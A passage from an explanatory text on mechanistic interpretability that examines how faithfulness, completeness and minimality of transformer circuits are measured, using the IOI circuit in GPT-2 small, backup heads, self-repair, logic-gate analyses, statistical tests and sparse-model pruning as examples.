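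Nobody can run this test in full on a circuit of realistic size. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million, and each one requires two averages over many sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled subsets in three ways. They drew ten at random, removed whole classes of heads such as the Name Movers, and ran a greedy search for high-scoring subsets. The search starts with an empty set. At each step it draws ten of the remaining heads at random and adds the one that raises the score most.

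Wang and colleagues found small scores for the random subsets and for the whole classes, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search then found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. For the worst subset, the gap between the circuit and the model is almost as large as the gap between a model that does the task well and one with no preference between the two names.

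These subsets don't show what the circuit is missing. One contains two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head, and the others are similarly mixed. The worst case could also be larger than 3.09, because a greedy search doesn't always find it. The paper's appendix gives a different rule for the search. Under that rule, the search adds the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own performance, and it considers the gap between the circuit and the model only when choosing which subsets to keep.

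The naïve circuit of 13 heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, but removing random subsets or whole classes of heads is enough to show that it is incomplete, because the model does much better than the circuit after the same removals. These milder tests distinguish the naïve circuit from the better, full circuit. The greedy search is the harshest test, and it gives both circuits similarly large incompleteness scores. An incompleteness score therefore means little unless we know how hard someone searched for a subset that produces a large gap between the circuit and the model.

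### The backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Movers while checking for anything they had missed. They ablated all three Name Movers at once and expected the model to fail, because these heads copy the right name to the output, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

Path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads now supplied the name. The eight heads with the largest effects were selected from those not already in another class. Four of them behave much like Name Movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Both Negative Name Movers also counteracted the right answer less strongly, and one of them, head 10.7, began to favour it.

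The naïve circuit fails when we remove its Name Movers because it has no other heads to replace them. The full circuit does better but may still not match the model. Without the Name Movers, the full circuit has a logit difference of 2.11, according to an appendix, while the model's falls by 5 percent to about 3.4. That gap of 1.3 is hard to call small. However, the two figures may come from different runs, since the same appendix implies a logit difference of 2.62 for the intact circuit, while the main text gives 3.10.

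Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation, now called self-repair, in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and resampled one attention layer at a time. A later attention layer often contributed more to the logit of the model's top answer, and late MLP layers that normally lower that logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it could still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

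In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text instead of a narrow task. They define self-repair as the part of a head's contribution that does not disappear when we ablate the head:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

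Part of this repair comes from LayerNorm rather than backup. Just before computing the logits, a transformer applies LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other contributions larger. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablation shrinks the stream enough to raise the rest by 2 percent. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, and the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

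Another part comes from components that oppose the ablated head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, as if something had repaired the other 0.7. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair after the loss of the IOI Name Movers to the two Negative Name Movers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition is already present in the undamaged model. Seven IOI heads fit its rule for how such opposition should respond to an ablation, and all seven counteract other heads in normal operation rather than starting to work when those heads fail.

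### Does a dormant backup belong in the explanation?

The incompleteness score does not distinguish overdetermination from preemption, as philosophers of causation do. In overdetermination, several causes are each sufficient and all of them operate, as in the OR example. In preemption, one cause operates and another would take over if it failed, as when a hospital runs on mains power with a generator on standby. Removing $C_1$ gives a score of 1 whether $C_2$ was running all along or started only when $C_1$ failed. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) classes backup heads as preemption and warns that ablating one component at a time systematically misses redundant causes of both kinds.

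One can argue that a dormant backup doesn't belong in an explanation of normal behaviour. A description of how the hospital gets its electricity on an ordinary day is accurate without the generator. Similarly, a circuit for IOI should show how the model picks "Mary" on ordinary sentences, when no heads are ablated. As Rushing and Nanda point out, ablation can put a model into states that no input produces, where its response may be an accident. The LayerNorm effect is an example. Including the backups also makes the circuit harder to understand, since they make up eight of the 26 heads.

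The argument for including the backups is that people who use a circuit can be misled without them. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour, and ablates only the three Name Movers because the explanation names no others, will find 95 percent of the logit difference intact. Rushing and Nanda also saw the backups copying names in more general text. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili trained GPT-2 small further on IOI sentences, and some of the backups turned into ordinary Name Movers. After three passes through the data, the contribution of head 10.10 had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. Someone relying on an explanation that left out that head would have had no warning of the change.

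McGrath and colleagues leave open whether to attribute a behavior to the layer that produces it in the intact network or to the parts that compensate when that layer is removed. The answer depends on whether the circuit is meant to show how the model does the task, in which case it can omit idle backups, or to include every part that can do the task. For IOI, the first claim is harder to defend without the backups, because they are not fully idle. Head 10.10 was already contributing 0.4 before the extra training, and Wang and colleagues found that the heads that took over after the ablation had been contributing slightly before it. Counterweights such as the Negative Name Movers belong in the circuit on either view, since they affect the output on every ordinary sentence.

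If we do want the backups, we need a way to find them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for heads that become important once the main heads are gone, and ranks them. Without using the published list of backups, it added the top eight heads to an IOI circuit that lacked backups. The enlarged circuit then responded to ablation much as the model does.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Most automatic searches miss redundant parts for a simpler reason, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains with three kinds of logic gate. Suppose two heads feed a third component. In an AND gate, the component works only if both heads supply their signal. In an OR gate, either signal is enough. In an ADDER gate, each signal adds its own share.

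The two directions of patching, corrupting a head in a normal run and restoring it in a corrupted one, give different results for each gate:

| Gate | Normal run | One head corrupted | Corrupted run | One head restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Corrupting a single head changes the output of AND and ADDER gates but not of an OR gate. Most circuit searches only corrupt heads, so they tend to miss the redundant heads in OR gates. Restoring a single head can reveal these, because it changes the output of OR and ADDER gates, though not of an AND gate.

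How many edges of an OR gate a circuit misses depends on the method used to find it. ACDC tests the first edge, finds no effect and discards it. Removing the second edge then has an effect, because it is the only one left, so ACDC keeps it. The circuit therefore contains only one of the two edges, and which one depends on the order of testing. EAP estimates the effect of each edge while all the others are in place, so it finds neither.

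To remedy this, Chen and colleagues search both by corrupting edges and by restoring them, then compare the results. Edges found only by corrupting belong to AND gates, edges found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and edges found both ways belong to ADDER gates. They applied this to IOI in GPT-2 small, then removed one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two was much worse than removing one. The OR result is partly built into the method, because an edge gets the OR label only if corrupting it had little effect.

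A comparison with the published IOI circuit is better evidence that the labels are meaningful. The OR gates almost always joined heads from the same class, as one would expect of interchangeable parts, and the AND gates usually joined heads from different classes. The combined search also gave more consistent circuits across runs. Chen and colleagues repeated a method that learns which edges to keep, using circuits of 1,000 edges for IOI. Pairs of circuits from the ordinary search differed on about 90 more edges than pairs from the combined search.

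The classification works only if the two searches return circuits of about the same size. If corrupting yields many more edges than restoring does, some ADDER edges will appear in only one list and be mislabelled as AND. The gates also describe parts that are all active at once, so both searches would probably miss a dormant backup head. Corrupting the head has no effect because it is idle, and neither does restoring it, since the activation copied from the normal run is also that of an idle head. Finding it requires removing the main heads first, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does.

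### Other meanings of completeness

Chen and colleagues test completeness by removing the circuit from the model and measuring how much the output changes. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should no longer be able to do the task. They chose this test over Wang and colleagues' score because a small sample of subsets may miss the ones that would show the circuit is incomplete. Samuel Marks and colleagues used a similar removal test in 2024 for circuits made of features.

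The test corresponds to setting $K$ to the entire circuit in the incompleteness score. It detects the missing half of the OR example, because the model still works without $C_1$. On its own, though, the test is easy to pass. Destroying one part of an AND gate disables the whole gate, so a circuit with only one edge from each AND gate can pass even though it can't do the task. In GPT-2 small, ablating the first MLP layer is enough to reverse the sign of the IOI logit difference. A circuit consisting of only that layer would look complete by this test but explain nothing about how the model chooses between Mary and John.

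By this measure, the circuits from Chen and colleagues' combined search were more complete than ordinary ones. In comparisons on three tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, removing the combined-search circuits did more damage. Both kinds were about equally faithful, so a researcher who checked only faithfulness would have had no reason to prefer the more complete circuits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the practical advantage of their circuits hard to demonstrate.

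Anthropic researchers gave "completeness" a different meaning in 2025, in work on attribution graphs. An attribution graph traces how features influence one another and the output for a single prompt. The features don't reproduce the model's activations exactly, so the graph also contains error terms for whatever they fail to capture. Completeness here is the share of influence in the graph that comes from features and input tokens instead of error terms. It measures how much of one run the graph covers, and it involves no ablation. A graph could score 100 percent and still omit backups, because they are idle in that run.

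A paper that calls its circuit complete may mean that the circuit responds to damage the same way the model does, that the model fails without the circuit, or that few error terms remain.

### A circuit for learning labels from a prompt

In November 2026, Gao and Gao applied Wang and colleagues' three criteria to a much larger circuit, for the task of labeling a sentence by following examples. A prompt might pair complaints with the made-up label "bar" and compliments with "foo", then end with a new complaint and an arrow. The model should then write "bar".

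In their account, about 20 heads in the middle layers record at each label what kind of sentence came before it. At the final arrow, about 90 heads in the upper layers, called readers, compare these records with the new sentence and collect the labels that match. Heads in the last layers turn the result into logits, and the brakes suppress the label that appeared last. Another group of heads detects whether any label has occurred twice, which helps activate the readers.

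The researchers first named 67 of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads. They then ablated heads in layers 0 to 27 one at a time and added twelve that seemed to matter, bringing the total to 79. After later tests with real words as labels, such as "animal" and "food", they added 110 more heads, all readers or brakes, for a total of 189. To test faithfulness, they kept the named heads and the late MLP layers and resampled all the remaining heads at the final arrow. The score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, which equals the logit difference when each label is a single token.

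| Heads kept at the final arrow | Score, labels like "foo" | Score, rarer labels like "quil" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79-head circuit | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189-head circuit | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set, about 79 heads | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao say the smaller circuit keeps about 60 percent of the model's score, but the table lists 49 percent for the first kind of label and 59 percent for the second. Using averages instead of resampling raises these to 60 and 77 percent. With either method, the circuit does far better than a random set of heads.

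The larger circuit, with 189 heads, scores more than twice as high as the whole model. Gao and Gao count this as success and conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. By Wang and colleagues' formula, though, it is less faithful than the 79-head circuit. For the first kind of label, its distance from the model is 0.89, compared with 0.28 for the smaller circuit and 0.69 for no heads at all. It scores higher than the model because many of the heads it leaves out lower the score. The larger circuit is therefore complete if it only has to include everything that helps produce the answer, but not if it has to include everything that affects the answer.

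The larger circuit is much closer to the model on the real-word labels that led to its expansion. Gao and Gao swapped the two words in half of the prompts to separate the part of the score that depends on the examples from the part that depends on the words' meanings. The 189 heads preserved all but 0.16 of the 2.87 points that depend on the examples. With averages instead of resampling, the heads exceeded the 2.87 points by 0.97.

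The test covers only the last stage of the computation. Everything before the final arrow runs as it does in the intact model, including the step that records what kind of sentence each label followed. The evidence for that step comes from separate patching experiments.

The choice of reference inputs also had a large effect. When Gao and Gao replaced activations with averages over ordinary text, their named heads did no better than random ones. In an early version of the resampling test, they took each replacement from the next prompt in the dataset. For labels like "foo", that prompt often had the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so the replacement activations could carry information that helped the circuit. The 79-head circuit appeared to exceed the model by 0.49 in this version, but fell short by 0.28 with properly matched prompts.

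To test completeness, they removed the unnamed heads one group of layers at a time. With 189 heads named, removing the others lowered the score only in layers 0 to 19, by 0.07 and 0.17 for the two kinds of label. They also checked that groups of heads chosen on one set of prompts kept their effect on another. Ablating 20 readers lowered the score by 0.74 on new prompts, while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers left it almost unchanged. This shows that the groups were not chosen by luck, which is another sense of "completeness".

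They don't report the incompleteness score, which would require removing subsets from both the circuit and the model, but their results suggest it could be high. With the rarer labels, ablating the unnamed heads of layers 22 and 23 together lowered the score by 0.36, although the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to only 0.01. Heads that seem unimportant or even unhelpful alone can evidently matter when others are missing, and subset removals are meant to detect that kind of dependence.

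Gao and Gao acknowledge that the circuit does not meet a strict standard of minimality. No single reader or brake is necessary, and removing any one head lowers the score by at most 0.14. They explain that no head directly adds more than 0.2 to the score, so a score of 1.3 needs at least seven contributors. Wang and colleagues' criterion is more lenient, because it counts a head as necessary if removing it matters once certain other heads are gone. Gao and Gao did not run that test.

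## Minimality: whether every part of the circuit is needed

The whole model, treated as a circuit, is perfectly faithful and complete. It has the same logit difference as the model, and removing the same heads from both leaves two identical networks, so every incompleteness score is 0. But a list of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small doesn't explain how the model chooses "Mary". The third criterion, minimality, therefore penalises a circuit for parts it doesn't need.

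### A score for each head

The obvious test is to remove each head in turn and see whether the circuit gets worse, but redundancy defeats it. In the OR example, the right explanation contains both sub-circuits, yet removing one head $v$ from $C_1$ has no effect while $C_2$ can still do the task. Wang and colleagues therefore remove a set $K$ of other heads first. The minimality score of $v$ is

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

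and a circuit is minimal if every head in it has a high score for at least one choice of $K$. For a head $v$ in $C_1$:

| Removed first ($K$) | Circuit without $K$ | Circuit without $K$ and $v$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $C_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Once we remove $C_2$, the task depends on $C_1$, so removing $v$ as well destroys the behaviour. The same argument works for the heads of $C_2$, so the combined circuit is minimal. A head that plays no part in the task would score 0 whatever we removed first.

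For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found a $K$ for each of the 26 heads that gave a score of at least 1 percent of the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The scores vary widely:

| Head | Class | Removed first | Logit difference before | After removing the head | Score, as share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate Token | The other two in its class | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
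| 5.9 | Induction | Both Negative Name Movers | 4.07 | 3.33 | 21% |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | The other two in its class | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 7.3 | S-Inhibition | The other three in its class | 0.43 | 0.24 | 5% |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | The name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that they did not interpret any irrelevant heads, though some contribute little. For the weakest heads, the evidence is a change of 0.04 in the logit difference. The paper's two figures for the intact circuit, 2.62 and 3.10, differ by twelve times as much. But the logit difference has already fallen to 0.45 by the time head 9.0 is removed, and 0.04 is 9 percent of that. The paper doesn't report scores for heads outside the circuit, so we can't tell whether a score of 1 percent is unusual.

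The score also ignores the direction of the effect. According to the explanation, head 9.6 copies the right name to the output, but removing it after the other two Name Movers raises the logit difference by 0.20. This shows that the head affects the logit difference, which is all that minimality requires, but it does little to confirm that the head copies the right name.

The researchers chose each $K$ themselves. Removing the rest of a head's class was usually enough, but some heads needed a more careful choice. Each head has $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) possible sets and needs only one good set to pass. A more thorough search therefore makes minimality easier to pass but completeness harder. With enough tries, a nearly useless head might reach 1 percent through some odd interaction.

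Raising the threshold would cause a different problem by excluding heads whose small contributions add up. If 100 heads each contributed 1 percent of a behaviour, a threshold of 2 percent would reject all of them, even though together they produce the whole behaviour.

### A standard for a useless edge

The 1 percent figure lacks a comparison with parts known to be useless. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) include such a comparison in a set of statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They treat a circuit as a set of edges and test it against three ideals. A circuit passes each test unless the data give strong evidence against it.

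The first test, equivalence, asks whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to do better on a random input. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the circuit passes if the data are compatible with

$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$$

so it should beat the model on roughly 40 to 60 percent of inputs. The size of the difference doesn't matter. A circuit that is always worse by a thousandth of a logit fails, and one that is too high by 3 logits on half the inputs and too low by 3 on the other half passes.

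The second test, independence, runs the model without the circuit. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the scores from the rest of the model should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores on the same inputs. This is stricter than the similar removal test that Chen and colleagues use for completeness, because any leftover relationship counts against the circuit even if the rest of the model performs badly.

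The third test is minimality. For each edge $e$, Shi and colleagues measure how much the circuit's score changes, on average, when they remove that edge alone:

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\big|$$

where $s$ is the score on input $x$ with right answer $y$, and $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without the edge. To find out what value a useless edge would have, they build "inflated" circuits. They add a random path from the model's input to its output, then remove one of the new edges and record the change. They repeat this 10,000 times for the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for the others.

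Each edge in the original circuit should change the score more than at least 90 percent of these randomly added edges do. For instance, if 90 percent of the added edges change the score by less than 0.02, an edge that changes it by 0.01 counts as unnecessary. The circuit fails if even one edge is found unnecessary after a correction for testing many edges at once.

The standard depends on a random path contributing nothing. If the circuit is missing something important, a random path may restore part of what is missing, and every other edge then needs a larger effect to count as necessary.

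### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two compiled Tracr models, whose correct circuits are known, and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. One of the four, the Induction circuit, continues repeated sequences. For example, it completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
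|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x's (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits are a check on the tests themselves, since a useful test should pass a correct circuit. The circuits pass the equivalence test by construction, because their output is identical to the model's.

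None of the four discovered circuits came close to equivalence. The IOI circuit beat the model on 24 percent of inputs, and the other three did so on 3 to 10 percent. The 24 percent figure is consistent with the IOI circuit having a lower average logit difference than the model, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

The passing results also need careful interpretation. The Induction circuit's data contain only 40 text passages, so the independence test may have been too weak to detect a real relationship. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often a bad circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests. The paper is also inconsistent about the Docstring circuit, which the main table lists as minimal even though an appendix reports that fewer than half its edges stand out from the random ones. In the main text, Shi and colleagues write that almost all random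 edges in that small model have an effect near zero, which makes the standard very easy to meet.

One test of minimality removes a circuit's edges in order, starting with the least important, to see how many are unnecessary. The Greater-Than circuit kept the same faithfulness after losing about 50 percent of its edges, and the IOI circuit after losing about 20 percent. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as edges were removed, which has been attributed to parts such as the Negative Name Movers.

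### Comparison with random circuits

A circuit that fails an ideal test can still be useful, so Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random circuits, built from random paths through the model. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges. The Induction and Docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 percent of the edges.

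Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. This remained true for all but Docstring when the random circuits could include edges from the circuit under test. Shi and colleagues conclude that the discovered circuits are "far from being random subnetworks".

This is good evidence that the published circuits were not lucky finds, but the test is easy to pass. The Greater-Than circuit passes even though half its edges have no noticeable effect. Shi and colleagues also warn against judging a circuit by removal alone, because for IOI and Greater-Than, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the circuit. This happened when the replacement activations came from altered versions of the same prompts, but not with zero ablation.

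### Dead weight or spare parts?

A removable edge may be irrelevant or a backup for another edge. The inflated-circuit test can't distinguish these cases because it removes one edge and leaves all the others in place, which corresponds to an empty $K$ in Wang and colleagues' score. Every head in the OR example would fail the test. If we then deleted parts until each remaining one mattered, we would be left with $C_1$ or $C_2$ alone, and the circuit would no longer be complete.

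Adding spare parts therefore makes a circuit more complete but less minimal in this sense. Wang and colleagues' version avoids the conflict by allowing a spare part's effect to be measured after the main part is removed, but it leaves researchers free to choose $K$. In the IOI circuit, the conflict mainly concerns the eight Backup Name Movers, which have some of the lowest minimality scores. Wang and colleagues included backups whose effect exceeded 2 percent after the Name Movers were removed. They call this cut-off arbitrary and report that the exact choice of backups makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

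The 20 percent of IOI edges that Shi and colleagues could remove may therefore include some that the circuit would need if other parts were damaged. One could check by removing the corresponding main edges first and repeating the test. The experiment measured only faithfulness, so the smaller circuit might be equally faithful but have a worse incompleteness score. The same problem arises on a larger scale in Gao and Gao's in-context-learning circuit, where no single head is necessary.

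### Four grades of minimality

Even without backups, "every part is needed" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate four of them with a toy network. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network combines all six parts with XOR. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, so the output is always $x_2$. A circuit is faithful here if it always outputs $x_2$.

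| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some part breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | $v_1$ |

The locally minimal circuit shows why testing parts one at a time is not enough. Removing either $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone leaves an unmatched copy of $x_1$ and makes the answer wrong, but removing both leaves the answer correct.

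A search that tries to delete each of the six parts in turn discards only $v_6$ and stops with five parts, although $v_1$ alone would be enough. Wang and colleagues' criterion would also accept the five-part circuit, since each part matters even when $K$ is empty. The five-part circuit, the pair $v_2, v_4$ and the single part $v_1$ all pass their tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The parts outside each of these circuits have no net effect, so the circuit and the model still agree whatever we remove from the circuit.

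### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Searching directly for the smallest circuit is probably not a practical way to avoid these traps. GPT-2 small has $2^{144}$ sets of heads, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, which is too many to check. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that there is probably no efficient general method either.

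They studied multi-layer perceptrons, the kind of network found in each MLP layer of a transformer, and treated single neurons as the parts. Their basic problem is to decide whether, for a given network, input and number $u$, some circuit of at most $u$ neurons gives the network's output on that input by itself. This problem is NP-complete. One can check a proposed circuit quickly, but no known algorithm always finds one in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

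If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a complexity class thought to be even harder, since checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a mismatch on any input. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size. Versions of the problem that use patching instead of deletion are also hard.

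Quasi-minimal circuits, by contrast, are easy to find. Suppose we line up a network's 1,000 neurons and find that deleting the first 500 leaves the output unchanged, while deleting the first 750 changes it. We then try 625, and keep halving the interval until we find a single neuron whose deletion, along with all those before it, changes the output. This takes about ten tests and produces a circuit with one part that we know is needed, though the others may not be.

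Adolfi and colleagues use this result to explain why automatic searches have had mixed results. ACDC, which deletes edges one at a time, runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problem in general. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can contain many unneeded parts. This is consistent with the excess edges that Shi and colleagues found, although ACDC did not produce the IOI circuit, and people can also include unneeded parts when they find circuits by hand.

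The proofs concern the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network could have some structure that makes its smallest circuits easier to find, but they think the experimental evidence so far is against this.

### Circuits with a proof of minimality

Hadad and colleagues show that simple deletion reaches a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary tests aren't monotonic. In the XOR network, adding $v_2$ to the faithful circuit $v_1$ makes it unfaithful, and in the IOI circuit, adding a Negative Name Mover can move the score away from the model's.

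They therefore make the test stricter. The circuit's output must stay within a set distance of the model's output for every input in a continuous range, such as all small changes to an image. This must hold for every replacement activation that inputs in a range at least as wide could produce. They prove that this test is monotonic if any mixture of those replacement activations is also allowed. They run the test with a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output over a range of inputs.

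Hadad and colleagues also use the verifier to find a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If the blocking sets are {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}, every faithful circuit must contain d and at least one other part, so it must have at least two parts. In some of their experiments, the circuit found by deletion was exactly as small as this bound, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

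They worked with small image classifiers whose circuits consist of neurons or image filters. In one experiment, they compared ordinary circuits, tested on sample images, with circuits that the verifier had certified over a range of inputs:

| Dataset | Ordinary: average size | Ordinary: holds over the range | Ordinary: time | Certified: average size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 | 50 min |
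| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 3 min |

The certified circuits hold over the whole range by definition, and they are only one to three parts larger than the circuits from the ordinary search. Some of the parts that the ordinary search discarded were therefore needed for slightly different images. Whether a circuit is minimal always depends on the chosen inputs and tolerance. The method can't yet handle large language models, because verifiers don't scale to them.

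### Models trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to change the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

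They then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. The parts of these circuits are much smaller than attention heads. A node is one neuron or one channel (a single coordinate) that a component reads, writes or uses internally, and an edge is one nonzero weight. An automatic procedure learned which nodes to keep, mean-ablating the rest, until the circuit just reached a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer.

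The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same loss in an ordinary model of similar overall ability. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Removing the circuits' nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

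Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about the intact model is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size. However, the simple description of this circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that also take part.

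The circuits are not strictly minimal, because the automatic procedure often left in nodes with a negligible effect, which the researchers removed by hand. A larger drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the approach to reach the most capable models. Training sparse models may not be the only way to get small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that in ordinary language models, circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of learned features.

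### When smaller means less faithful

Searching for small circuits can produce misleading ones. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori trained similar models on short stories and largely reproduced the difference in size, though less clearly on one of three tasks. He then applied the pruning procedure to a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Rita went to the shop," the circuit had to output "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one, instead of "she" or "he". The procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, but the nonsense circuit was still small enough to be mistaken for a real finding.

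With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can apparently assemble a mechanism that the model does not use. On the real pronoun task, one attention head in the full model attends back to the name, which is a crucial part of what the model does. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends evenly to all the words, and the circuit works without the original pattern only because the nodes it kept respond to nothing but names.

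A third task was a simplified version of IOI, with prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the model should continue with "him". The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Drori ran the procedure 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent, but many of the 77 circuits gave it almost none, because they had learned to choose the opposite of the second name's gender.

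Part of the cause is a LayerNorm effect that also contributes to self-repair. Here, it lets a few weak nodes produce a confident answer. When Drori fixed LayerNorm's scaling at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scaling improved performance on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another, so it is not a complete remedy.

These results are stronger evidence against the pruning procedure than against sparse training. Drori also mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation used by Gao and colleagues, but he later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the pronoun circuit would have had about 100 nodes instead of 10.

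## Illusions that survive causal tests: patching a single direction

The labels for BERT's neuron 221 came only from reading sentences. Activation patching is a stronger test because it measures an effect on the output. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that an explanation can pass this test and still misdescribe the model. The problem arises when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component, especially when they find that direction by searching for a large effect.

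### Why researchers patch directions

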